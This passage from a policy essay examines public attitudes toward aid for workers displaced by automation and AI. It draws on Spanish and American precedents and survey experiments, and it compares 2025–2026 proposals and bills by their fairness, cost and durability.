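| Daily duties | None for early retirees | Approved activity or attendance |
| Help for the area | €250 million promised | Volunteer work |
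| Pay of people still in work | Minimum wage up 22% in January 2019 | Lower pay for many new hires from 2007 |

Whether people noticed the cost probably mattered more than who paid it. Taxpayers funded the Spanish deal from the start, and it won votes, whereas the Jobs Bank angered people while private companies were paying for it. The Spanish deal was cheap and barely made the national news. The Jobs Bank became a public issue when its sponsors asked for billions, and Congress then had the power to end it.

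Visible idleness seems to have mattered more. Early retirees in Spain did not work either, and the government paid them for longer than many people stayed in the Jobs Bank. But voters see someone who stops work at 50 after decades underground as respectably retired, and retired miners did not have to sit in a shed. Mellon, with 34 years of service, would easily have met a Spanish-style length-of-service test, and could have looked retired rather than idle under such a scheme. He asked GM for a retirement payment instead of more years in the programme.

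Age matters partly because of the same change of label. Many people in the Jobs Bank were around 50, so they may not have been much younger than the Spanish retirees. But the Spanish rules tied the pension to age and service, which meet the reciprocity criterion of deservingness, while the American rules gave a worker with one year of service the same guarantee as one with thirty. The Spanish approach suits workers close to retirement, but it would be a costly way to support a 31-year-old.

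The best-supported explanation is that the Spanish settlement helped the mining areas as well as the miners, although the evidence is indirect. Towns with more miners did not reward the Socialists more, which suggests that payments to individuals were not the main attraction. Many residents stood to gain from new local employers, and people in declining regions often resent being overlooked. The Jobs Bank sent volunteers into schools and parks, but it offered no comparable plan for a city like Flint. The effect of the Spanish investment is hard to separate from the role of the unions, which vouched for both the investment and the pensions.

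Cuts for people still in work probably made the Jobs Bank harder to defend. Multinational Monitor reports that the union accepted a two-tier wage system in its 2007 contracts, under which many new hires would earn far less than existing workers. A new worker on the assembly line could therefore earn much less than an older colleague who was paid without working on it. In Spain, by contrast, the minimum wage had just risen and unemployment was falling. The mines were also all closing, so few working miners were left to compare themselves with those who had gone. Nobody has measured how much any of this affected opinion, and the surviving complaints from American union members are about idleness rather than their own pay.

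Spanish voters also judged their deal very early, three months after parliament approved it, whereas the worst criticism of the Jobs Bank came more than twenty years after it began. In its first months, the Jobs Bank had looked like a success to both sides. The Spanish government expected payments to early retirees under its previous plans to last 12 to 14 years on average, so many of the 2018 pensions will probably run into the 2030s. They may never attract the same anger, because the number of recipients can only fall once the mines have closed, whereas the Jobs Bank could grow whenever car sales fell, which was also when the companies could least afford it.

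## What experiments show about aid for people replaced by machines and AI

The Spanish miners and the American car workers differed in age, pay, location and much else, so we can't tell from the two cases how much it mattered that machines had taken some of the jobs. Survey experiments can isolate that factor by describing a person who has lost a job, varying the cause at random and asking respondents what help the person should get. The people described are imaginary and respondents give up nothing by answering, but the method can show whether respondents think someone replaced by a machine has a better claim to aid than someone who lost a job because the employer was badly run.

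### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, respondents read a short description that varies in only one detail. For example, 1,000 people might read about a welder who lost a job to a robot, while another 1,000 read about the same welder losing it to a cheaper worker. Because researchers assign the versions at random, the two groups should be alike in income, politics and everything else. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second want the welder to receive benefits, the 10-point difference must come from the cause of the job loss or from chance.

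In a conjoint experiment, respondents usually see two people side by side, with traits such as age, education and former pay drawn at random, and choose which of them should get help. Researchers then compare how often respondents choose people with each trait. Suppose half of the people described have a degree, and respondents choose graduates 45% of the time and non-graduates 55% of the time. In half of all pairs, both people have the same education, so those pairs cannot add to the gap. The whole gap must come from the mixed pairs, in which respondents choose the graduate only 40% of the time. A 10-point effect in this design therefore means a 60–40 split when the two people differ on that trait.

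### Whether a machine makes job loss blameless

In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology* (Werfel, Witko and Heinrich, 2022), each respondent in a nationally representative sample of Americans read about a worker replaced by technology, a foreign worker or a domestic worker. Respondents blamed the worker less when the replacement was technology or a foreigner than when it was a domestic worker. One plausible reason is that an employer who replaces one domestic worker with another seems to have compared the two and preferred the new one.

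The researchers also report that fault "mediated" support for unemployment benefits, meaning that the cause of the job loss changed how much people blamed the worker, and people who blamed the worker less were more willing to pay benefits. The evidence that blame affects support is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign the cause of the job loss but not the blame. Generous people may blame workers less and also be more willing to pay benefits.

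The Spanish experiments in *Automation versus openness* compared a wider range of causes of job loss. In late 2018, more than 3,000 people of working age saw pairs of unemployed workers and chose which one should have priority for a guaranteed income with no time limit. Each worker had lost their job for one of seven reasons. Workers replaced by robots or software were 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than workers dismissed for low productivity. But they were chosen no more often than workers whose employer had moved production to China or Portugal, lost out to foreign products or closed because of bad management. Workers dismissed because of illness were chosen most often.

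American law gave Ruth, who lost her sewing job to imports, far more help than Dana, who lost her job to a machine, but these Spanish respondents would have treated the two women alike.

The same respondents read about a company that dismisses almost all its workers and moves production elsewhere, where either new staff or robots will do the work. About 57% wanted the government to compensate the dismissed workers and 79% wanted it to offer them training, even though they were reminded that both cost money. Neither figure differed measurably between the new-staff and robot versions.

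### Why people can accept automation and still support aid

*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) found the same lack of effect in an experiment with 2,977 Americans. All of them read an article about a food manufacturer that was laying off a fifth of its staff. For one group, the article gave no reason for the layoffs. The other two groups read that machines would take over part of the production, and one of these groups first read that the US government ranks among the most effective in the world.

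When no cause was given, close to 75% of respondents supported financial assistance for the workers and a similar share supported retraining. Mentioning machines made practically no difference to support for these policies. The estimated change was 0.002 of a standard deviation, and the sample was large enough that an effect above about 0.08 is unlikely.

Ladreit's explanation is that Americans do not see automation as especially unfair. Respondents who read that workers had lost their jobs to machines found the loss no more unfair than respondents who were given no cause. About 40% of them also said that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if the work is better and cheaper, compared with 36% of those given no cause. The other 60% or so preferred limits on how many jobs businesses can replace.

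However, whether the firm behaved fairly is separate from whether its former workers deserve help. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, by Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, examined both questions in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Some respondents read only about the job losses that a firm's new technology would cause. Others read a general statement that the technology would have both costs and benefits. A third group saw the product's price and the numbers of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs before and after the change.

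Information about benefits made the firm's decision seem fairer. The average rating was 3.23 among people who read only about the costs, 3.37 among those who saw figures for the benefits, and 3.68 among those who read the general statement about them. The information had no significant effect on support for any of eight policies, which included social spending on laid-off workers, a universal payment, guaranteed jobs, retraining and a tax on firms that replace people with machines. On a five-point scale, support for social spending stayed close to 3.7 and support for retraining close to 4.0.

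A politician who persuades voters that AI is good for the economy therefore shouldn't expect them to become less willing to help the people it displaces. Convincing voters that automation is unjust also does little to help a politician who wants more generous aid, unless the argument is about something broader. However, *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) cites a survey experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which support for redistribution rose when the text about automation stressed fairness.

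Most of these results fit together once we look at what each researcher compared the machine with.

| Cause compared with a machine | Study | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's low productivity | *Automation versus openness* | 20 points more likely to get priority for aid |
| Replacement by a domestic worker | Werfel and colleagues | Less blame, which went with more support for benefits |
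| Offshoring, foreign competition or bad management | *Automation versus openness* | No difference |
| No cause given for a mass layoff | Ladreit | No difference |

People are more willing to support aid for workers replaced by machines than for workers who lost their jobs for reasons that reflect badly on them. They are no more willing to support it than when the job loss had another cause beyond the worker's control. Petersen's theory of the unlucky and the lazy roughly predicts this, because a worker who already seems plainly unlucky can't seem much unluckier. The pattern also suggests that the public sees little reason to give people displaced by AI more than others who lost work through no fault of their own.

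### When the displaced worker is a graduate

In most of these experiments, the displaced workers had factory jobs or no stated occupation. AI may displace analysts, programmers and claims handlers, whom the public is in some ways less inclined to help. In the American experiment by Diessner and colleagues, a university education made an unemployed person 10 points less likely to be chosen for income assistance.

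Respondents favoured unemployed workers without degrees over graduates. The researchers had considered that the opposite might happen, since Americans often hear that education is the way to get ahead and might have blamed non-graduates for not getting a degree. When people compared two unemployed workers, they seem to have given more weight to who would cope better than to who could have prepared better.

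The Spanish respondents also favoured people who were older, had less education or had earned less. The age effect was large. Being middle-aged rather than young raised a person's chance of being chosen about as much as losing a job to technology rather than to low productivity. If the effects add up, as the analysis assumes, a young worker replaced by technology would have been about as likely to be chosen as a middle-aged worker dismissed for low productivity.

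This is awkward for AI transition policy because the clearest sign of harm from AI so far is the fall in hiring of workers in their early twenties. The cause of the insurance worker's job loss would have increased support for helping her, but her education, her salary and probably her age would have reduced it. A programme reserved for people displaced by AI would pay many people like her. Voters might agree that she is blameless and still think others should get help first.

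Graduates also make up a growing share of the people who need help. Diessner and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly 37% of unemployed Americans had a four-year degree at the start of 2026, the highest share on record. People may come to see graduates as more vulnerable. The experiment gives some reason to expect this, since respondents became less willing to help graduates after reading that computers had favoured them. But none of these studies tested whether respondents would become more willing to help graduates after reading that AI had hurt them.

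### When people think about their own jobs

People still in work might become more generous if they expect to need the aid themselves. Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans in the labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Golin and Rauh then told some respondents the average risk that workers in the same occupation had reported in an earlier survey.

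Some people learned that their colleagues were much more worried than they were. Those who saw a figure at least 50 points above their own estimate wanted an average income tax rate about 4 points higher than they otherwise would have. They also wanted a universal payment more than twice as large. They became more interested in joining a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

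The simple correlation between fear of job loss and preferred tax rates was much stronger than the effect found in the experiment. People who saw no risk to their job wanted a tax rate below 15%, and people who were certain of losing it wanted about 33%, a gap of more than 18 points. Part of that gap probably reflects other differences between anxious and confident workers. The experiment may also understate the effect of fear, since people do not fully believe every figure a survey shows them.

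Warnings about the economy in general have much less effect. In Ladreit's experiment, reading about machines made people more pessimistic about technology's impact on American workers but not on their own careers. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at various dates between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on the safety net. These results alone don't show that people want more aid only when the threat becomes personal.

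Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, mention earlier experiments by Zhang in which even job-specific information about risk changed people's beliefs but not the policies they wanted. In their own experiment, the researchers asked 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts to do three office tasks, such as improving an email about a workplace dispute. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it were no more afraid for their own jobs and liked AI more, yet they supported more generous social policies.

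The researchers think that using the tool made people realise that others would lose out. This is plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. The experiment also took place in July 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now. A claims handler who watches a current system finish a day's work in minutes may well feel less safe.

#### What threatened workers want

The 2024 *Risks that Matter* survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that fear of AI increases support for some policies much more than others. The survey questioned more than 27,000 people in 27 countries. About 35% thought AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years, with little difference between education levels. The table shows approximate support for each policy after adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics.

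| Policy | People who feel threatened by AI | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | 60% | 47% |
| Universal payment | 55% | 50% |
| Retraining | 53% | Just over 60% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | Nearly half | Nearly half |

This is a survey rather than an experiment, so fear may not explain these differences. In it, people who might need retraining liked it less than people who felt safe did. Yet retraining is the most popular kind of help in almost every study here, including *Policy interventions for the future of work* (Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Australians. People in secure jobs may be choosing the help they think others ought to want, much as the insurance worker's friends might tell her to take the course she considers a waste of time.

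The OECD survey also measured resentment directly. People who thought many claimants do not deserve their benefits were less likely to support unemployment benefits or a universal payment, but more likely to support retraining and taxes on robots. Distrust of claimants can therefore go together with a wish to make companies pay, and a government would misjudge these voters if it took their support for a robot tax as support for generous aid.

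Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, mention an experiment that found a similar split. Watching videos of a language model doing one of the main tasks of their own occupation affected workers' support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not their support for ordinary redistribution.

Battiston and colleagues gave 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians either no statement or a made-up political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. Among those given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic version raised this by about 7 points and the optimistic one lowered it by about 3. Yet all three versions slightly increased support for a group of redistributive policies that included minimum wages, a universal payment and higher unemployment benefits. Because optimism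 and pessimism moved support for these policies in the same direction, the content of the message probably mattered less than having just thought about the subject.

The study also shows that survey answers can differ widely from behaviour. Nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% did so when given the link. Signing is free and takes a minute, whereas most of the policies in these experiments would cost taxpayers money for years.

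### Blame that falls on trade and immigrants

If people accept automation fairly calmly, something else must explain why workers exposed to it have often turned to parties that oppose immigration and trade. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic losses and discount technology as a cause. Using American survey data, Wu found that workers whose jobs were easier to computerise were more likely to want less immigration and oppose free trade agreements.

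Workers who blame imports may be partly right, because many jobs are exposed to both machines and foreign competition. Wu's result weakened but remained after accounting for how exposed each job was to offshoring and imports. Golin and Rauh also cite research suggesting that opportunistic politicians direct the blame towards foreigners. If so, workers may know about the machines but hear only one kind of solution.

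Ladreit concludes from a more direct experiment that misperceptions about the cause of layoffs explain part of the hostility to trade and immigration that follows automation. Among people who read about layoffs with no stated cause, those who said they had once lost a job to a robot supported immigration restrictions more strongly than the others did, by 0.42 of a standard deviation, and tariffs by 0.27. Among people who read that machines had caused the layoffs, the differences were 0.16 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant.

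The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference was 0.42 in one group and 0.16 in another, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way, so the change between them could easily be chance. Also, people who report that a robot took their job have already identified the cause of their own loss correctly, so the article may instead have corrected their guess about why somebody else was laid off.

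Ladreit's main comparison is more reliable because it uses the whole sample. In that comparison, naming machines as the cause did not change support for tariffs and immigration limits. So automation does not seem to provoke hostility to foreigners once people know it is the cause.

In a Spanish experiment about a relocating company, respondents were more likely to want the government to stop the move if the new workers were foreign. Support for stopping it was 48% if the company was hiring elsewhere in Spain, 55% if the new workers were Portuguese and 57% if they were Chinese. Replacing the workers with robots, whether in Spain or in China, did not increase support. Offshoring visibly benefits foreign workers, whereas a robot has no nationality and earns no wage.

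AI could weaken or strengthen this pattern. The cause is easier to see when an employer announces that an AI system will do the work, and the companies that sell such systems are well known. But much of the effect so far consists of jobs that employers never advertised, so unsuccessful applicants see no such announcement and can just as easily blame foreign graduates or offshoring.

People also react differently to AI and to offshoring when both would have the same effects on jobs and prices. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians that varied these effects. Respondents preferred AI to offshoring, and the preference was strongest among Democrats. They cared at least as much about changes in prices as about changes in employment. Lower prices may therefore make people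 still in work more tolerant of AI, but they don't specifically help people who lost their jobs.

### Benefits higher than a working neighbour's pay

Respondents in these experiments judged whether to help, which of two unemployed people to help first, or how large a payment everybody should receive. None of the experiments described a displaced worker who gets more money than somebody still in work, so they provide no evidence about the situation in 2020, when a laid-off American cashier could receive more than a colleague who was still working.

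The omission matters because support for aid in principle is high in all of these countries. Three-quarters of Ladreit's respondents supported financial assistance without being told how much it would be. Most of them probably imagined something modest. They might not support a benefit equal to 80% of the insurance worker's old salary.

The survey for *What is Work For?* comes closest to testing an unusually generous payment. Julian Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their job, with offers of up to 120% of their salary. Jacobs did not ask them to judge a displaced neighbour who received that much.

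The answers still suggest how people who keep their jobs might react to aid for those who lose theirs. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their pay to leave. The median worker would leave for 70% of their salary among those who valued their work mainly for its pay and benefits, 80% among those who valued the work for its own sake, and 60% among those who cared most about status. So a displaced colleague on an 80% benefit would have a deal that many people still in work say they would take. Some of them might reasonably ask why they would have to lose their job to get it.

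Envy may be weaker than these figures imply. Unlike people who choose to accept a permanent guaranteed income, displaced workers did not choose to leave their jobs, and their benefits usually end. Four-fifths of the people in the survey were also satisfied with their jobs. Those who valued work for its purpose or the company of colleagues might think a displaced colleague has lost something that money cannot replace.

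A vignette experiment could settle much of this cheaply. Researchers could describe a claims handler replaced by an AI system, randomly vary her benefit between 50% and 120% of what a working colleague earns, and ask respondents in similar jobs what they think of it. They would need to ask separately about anger at her, at her former employer and at the government. A respondent who objects to the 120% benefit might want it cut or might want the colleague to earn more.

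## Proposals to help workers displaced by AI, 2025 to 2026

Since early 2025, AI companies, think tanks and members of Congress have published plans for helping people whom AI puts out of work. The plans differ mainly in who would qualify. Some would help only people who lost their jobs to AI, some would improve benefits for anyone out of work, and some would pay everyone, including people who keep their jobs. Others would create no new programme. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these plans.

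### Aid reserved for people whom AI displaces

The most familiar idea is to copy Trade Adjustment Assistance, with AI instead of imports as the qualifying cause. Manning (2025), who studies AI's effects on jobs, called in March 2025 for research into a "scalable automation adjustment assistance program". In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) described a version by Manning and Suchet Mittal. It would cost about $700 million a year at first, about as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance, and the budget would rise or fall with the number of people AI displaced. A tax on the AI revenue of very large firms could help fund a bigger programme. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, says the ideas in the article are not necessarily its positions.

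Trade Adjustment Assistance cost about $22,500 a year in income support and training for a typical recipient. At that rate, the starting budget of $700 million would pay for about 31,000 people. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a scenario in which AI leaves the United States with 2% fewer workers, a loss of more than 3 million. Supporting all of them at the same rate would cost around $75 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the starting budget.

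AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes AI displacement insurance that all workers, including freelancers and gig workers, would pay into. Companies that used more AI would contribute more. Payments would depend on a person's previous wage, their chances of finding work and how much retraining they needed. Recipients who later earned more than $400,000 a year within five years would repay some of the money.

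Compulsory contributions should help with reciprocity, because recipients would have paid in beforehand. But they could also create a new grievance if, for example, a cook contributed for ten years and got nothing from the fund when the restaurant closed for reasons other than AI.

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, the emphasis would shift to an income guarantee. In autumn 2026 the Brookings Institution published Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which estimates the cost of another insurance scheme against disruption from AI. Robert Litan, an economist, has argued for wage insurance since the early 2000s.

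Administrators of a targeted programme would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, and employers could have an incentive to misreport the cause. If the benefit were generous and cost the employer nothing, a firm could help departing staff by blaming AI for an ordinary cutback. If a firm's contributions to the programme rose with its use of AI, it would have a reason to deny AI's role.

### Better benefits for anyone out of work

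The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against targeted aid, with the line "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." Nobody knows which jobs AI will take. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that medical schools should stop training radiologists, yet radiology jobs are more popular than ever. If Congress had created a subsidy for displaced radiologists, the money would have gone to the wrong people. Unemployment insurance already exists in every state and pays people who lose their jobs, whether or not AI is the cause.

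The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers. Leibenluft's plan, described earlier, would raise benefits for all displaced workers and add a small supplement for those AI hits hardest.

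*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller 2026), written for the centrist think tank Third Way, proposes a national minimum unemployment benefit, looser eligibility rules and longer payments that start automatically when layoffs rise. It also proposes wage insurance for workers over a certain age who take a lower-paid job because of AI. The plan is therefore partly targeted, since a 56-year-old analyst displaced by AI could get wage insurance that a cook of the same age whose restaurant failed could not.

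The money would come from people with large investments. Horwitz and Moller estimate that taxing investment income more like wages would raise about $40 billion a year. They also want to tax gains on inherited assets, which could raise more than $200 billion over a decade. Together the two changes could raise about $60 billion a year, and most people who live on their wages would pay none of it.

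Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which came out in June, also relies mainly on general aid. It sets out three levels of response:

- At about 5% unemployment, the government would offer wage insurance and training grants, and open investment accounts for more Americans.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance for everyone who qualifies and add extra help for the industries AI hits hardest. People who had used up their benefits, or had searched for a first job without success, could get a monthly payment.
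- If unemployment passed its historical peaks, it would keep paying benefits for as long as conditions required, and might need new taxes on AI or capital.

The payment for people who have never found a job would reach the young graduates whom most other plans miss. At the highest level, Anthropic recommends that long-running benefits gradually converge on the same amount for everyone, because paying people according to their old wages becomes "harder to rationalize on fairness or fiscal grounds". Germany made a similar change in 2005 with Hartz IV, which solved one fairness problem but created another by putting a welder with 30 years of contributions on the same rate as a neighbour who had never worked.

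### Payments, shares and jobs for everyone

OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund in a 13-page paper published in April 2026. According to Cor Summit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would provide part of the starting money, the fund would invest in AI firms and other businesses, and every American citizen would have a stake. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that the paper also includes direct dividends for citizens and safety nets that expand automatically. OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

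Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That is consistent with paying out 5% of $7 trillion, which is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

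Sanders also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any fall in their value. That is only partly right, because the public would own half the stock. The government would owe nobody money, but the public's shares would lose value and the payments would probably shrink.

Interest in public ownership extends beyond the left. Garekar (2026) reported in June, in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, that President Trump was preparing to discuss government equity stakes with the heads of AI companies. However, the Treasury could keep the returns from such stakes rather than pay them out as dividends.

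Representative Greg Casar would offer displaced workers jobs instead of payments. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a Work Protection Administration that would give states, cities, unions and charities grants to employ people in housing, infrastructure, childcare and elder care. AI companies would pay a tax on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell (the chunks of text that AI models process), whichever is higher. People in these jobs would avoid the suspicion of idleness that damaged the Jobs Bank, provided their work was visibly useful.

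### The case for no new programme

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm argue that AI does not call for a larger safety net. Gramm is a former Republican senator, and Solon is a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute. They argue that earlier programmes did little for people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. They also argue that a country gains most from new technology when workers move quickly to more productive jobs, and that government support could leave millions idle.

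The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance only partly supports them, because evaluations of its training found conflicting results, while its wage insurance paid for itself. The objection is stronger against long benefits for people who aren't working than against wage insurance, which only people with jobs receive.

### Which proposals became bills

Four of these ideas, or versions of them, reached Congress in 2026.

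| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | 18 June | Senator Bernie Sanders | Take half the stock of the largest AI companies and pay everyone a dividend |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | 7 August | Representative Greg Casar | Tax AI companies to create public jobs |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | September | Senator Mark Kelly | Tax large technology companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a credential and a stronger safety net |
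| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | 23 October | Senator Ron Wyden | Set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more workers and pay for longer when unemployment is high |

Senator Mark Kelly's proposed tax would feed a trust fund called the AI Horizon Fund. In *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), he presents the fund as support for workers, jobseekers and communities. In *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), one supporter says the industry would pay "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone".

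CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes Wyden's proposal as one of a series of bills, many focused on training. The four sponsors in the table are three Democrats and Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. Roll Call considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the other three bills faced the same obstacle.

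Wyden's bill would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. An automatic rule is quicker than waiting for Congress to act, but AI may not push unemployment that high. In the harshest scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, 6% fewer people have jobs, but the unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points because many people without jobs stop looking for work. If the rate started at around 4.5%, it would reach about 6.5%, below both Wyden's threshold and the 10% in Anthropic's framework. People who stop looking for work also can't normally claim unemployment benefits.

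### An analyst and two cooks

Suppose an AI system replaces an analyst who earned $90,000 a year, and a restaurant closes and lays off a cook who earned $32,000. Both spend a year out of work. Another cook, at a nearby restaurant, still earns $32,000.

Ordinary unemployment insurance pays the cook and the analyst half of their old weekly wages for 26 weeks, up to a cap that varies by state and is $600 a week in this example. The cook gets $308 a week, or about $8,000 in total. Half of the analyst's weekly wage is $865, so the analyst gets the capped $600 a week, or $15,600 in total.

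Targeted aid instead pays the analyst 70% of the old wage for the whole year. The 70% rate is an assumption, close to the 72% Spain paid its retired miners. The universal design gives everyone $5,000 on top of their wages or unemployment insurance. The table shows each person's pre-tax income for the year.

| Person | Ordinary unemployment insurance | Targeted aid at 70% | $5,000 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
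| Analyst displaced by AI | $15,600 | $63,000 | $20,600 |
| Cook laid off when the restaurant closed | $8,000 | $8,000 | $13,000 |
| Cook still working | $32,000 | $32,000 | $37,000 |

Targeted aid is the design most likely to turn people against its recipients. The analyst laid off because of AI gets almost eight times as much as the laid-off cook, who is no more to blame for losing a job, and almost twice as much as the cook who still works. Either cook could fairly ask why losing a job to AI deserves more compensation than losing one because a restaurant failed. Analysts could also resent officials who reject their claims because the employer gave another reason for the layoff.

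If Congress created no new programme, all three would have ordinary unemployment insurance. Under it, neither person out of work gets more than the working cook, but the analyst loses 83% of a year's income. Anger over that loss would probably fall on the employer, the AI company and the politicians who had done nothing, especially if AI companies were making record profits.

Everyone would get the universal payment, so the two cooks would have little reason to resent the analyst. But $5,000 would not cover the analyst's mortgage for long, so anger at companies and politicians could remain. People could also argue about who counts as "everyone". OpenAI's plan would give a stake to citizens, while Sanders speaks of everyone in America. Voters who resent immigrants might object to the broader version, much as many Germans did when Ukrainian refugees could claim the basic benefit.

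### What each design would cost

Now suppose a million people are in the analyst's position and another million are in the laid-off cook's.

| Design | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment insurance for both groups | $23.6 billion |
| 70% for the analysts, ordinary insurance for the cooks | $71 billion |
| 70% for both groups | $85.4 billion |
| Ordinary insurance for both groups, plus $5,000 for 340 million people | About $1.72 trillion |

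Giving the laid-off cooks the same 70% as the analysts adds only $14.4 billion to the cost of targeted aid, because the cooks' wages were low. The real difference would be larger, since far more people lose work for ordinary reasons than have so far lost it to AI. With seven million cooks instead of one million, the difference could reach $100 billion, although most would find work before the year ended. Better benefits for everyone would also give more people a reason to look for work less urgently, though evidence from 2020 suggests the effect on employment would be modest.

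American wages total roughly $13 trillion a year. If a flat tax on wages paid for everything beyond ordinary insurance, the working cook would pay about $120 a year for targeted aid and $150 for the 70% benefit for both groups. These sums are small, so the cook would be more likely to resent the analyst's $63,000 than the tax. The universal payment would cost the cook about $4,200 in tax, leaving a gain of only $800.

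If a tax on AI companies funded the payment instead, the cook would keep the full $5,000. But a fund with a 5% return would need $34 trillion to pay it every year, almost five times what Sanders expects to raise by taking half the stock of the largest AI companies. For now, the $5,000 payment would therefore also need money from workers or other taxpayers.

### How much support each design has

Most Americans support help for people who have lost work to machines, but the experiments described earlier found no more support when a machine had taken the job than when the worker had lost it for another reason that was nobody's fault. This is evidence of public support for helping the analyst, but not for paying the analyst more than the cook. A survey asking people to choose between 70% of the old wage for the analyst alone and the same rules for both would be a much better test.

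In the OECD's 2024 survey, a universal payment had slightly more support than more generous unemployment benefits. A public wealth fund might be more popular because the money would come from company stock rather than income tax, but it might also put off people who dislike state ownership. Solon and Gramm's position looks less popular, since most of Ladreit's American respondents supported financial assistance after a mass layoff.

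Retraining has the broadest support. In *The Coming AI Backlash* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Magistro and colleagues report more results from their experiment with 6,000 Americans and Canadians. Each person read four of 81 scenarios about the effects of AI or offshoring on jobs and prices, then rated possible responses from one to five. Retraining averaged about 4, followed by regulation and then social spending, which had much less support among Republicans.

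Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 overall and limits on trade 3.2. Republicans rated immigration limits 4.0, higher than any other response, including retraining, but none of the plans described here includes them. Magistro and colleagues add that governments can often tighten immigration rules without new laws or large budgets, so politicians may find these limits easier to deliver than any kind of aid.

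### Whether promises of compensation would last

In the same article, Magistro and colleagues warn that governments may promise compensation and then fail to pay it. They call this a time-inconsistency problem, in which people who make a promise later lose their reason to keep it. Before a technology spreads, those who expect to gain from it need public support, so they offer to compensate those who will lose. Once firms everywhere depend on the technology, reversing the change would cost too much. By then the winners are richer and more powerful and no longer need the losers' consent, so governments underfund or abandon the compensation.

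Trade Adjustment Assistance fits this account well. Congress repeatedly expanded the programme when presidents needed votes for trade deals, then let it lapse in 2022. The Spanish coal agreement is a counterexample. The government promised the mining districts €250 million and reported spending three times that by the end of 2023, after the mines had closed.

One way to make a promise harder to break is to transfer the assets early. Sanders's fund would own its stock before any mass layoffs, and Anthropic wants to open investment accounts now so the money has time to grow. People would probably fight harder to keep an account in their own name than a benefit they might need one day. But early transfers don't guarantee the payments. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982, but since 2016 it has usually paid less than its old formula would have.

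Congress could also write its response to job losses into law in advance. Casar's bill, for example, would raise the tax on AI companies when unemployment rises. A later Congress could repeal the rule, but it would have to do so openly, while many people were losing their jobs.

The number of people with a stake in a programme also matters. So few workers received Trade Adjustment Assistance that most voters probably didn't notice when it lapsed. Far more people have claimed unemployment insurance or expect to need it. The argument about broken promises is therefore strongest against aid reserved for people displaced by AI, especially if they are few.

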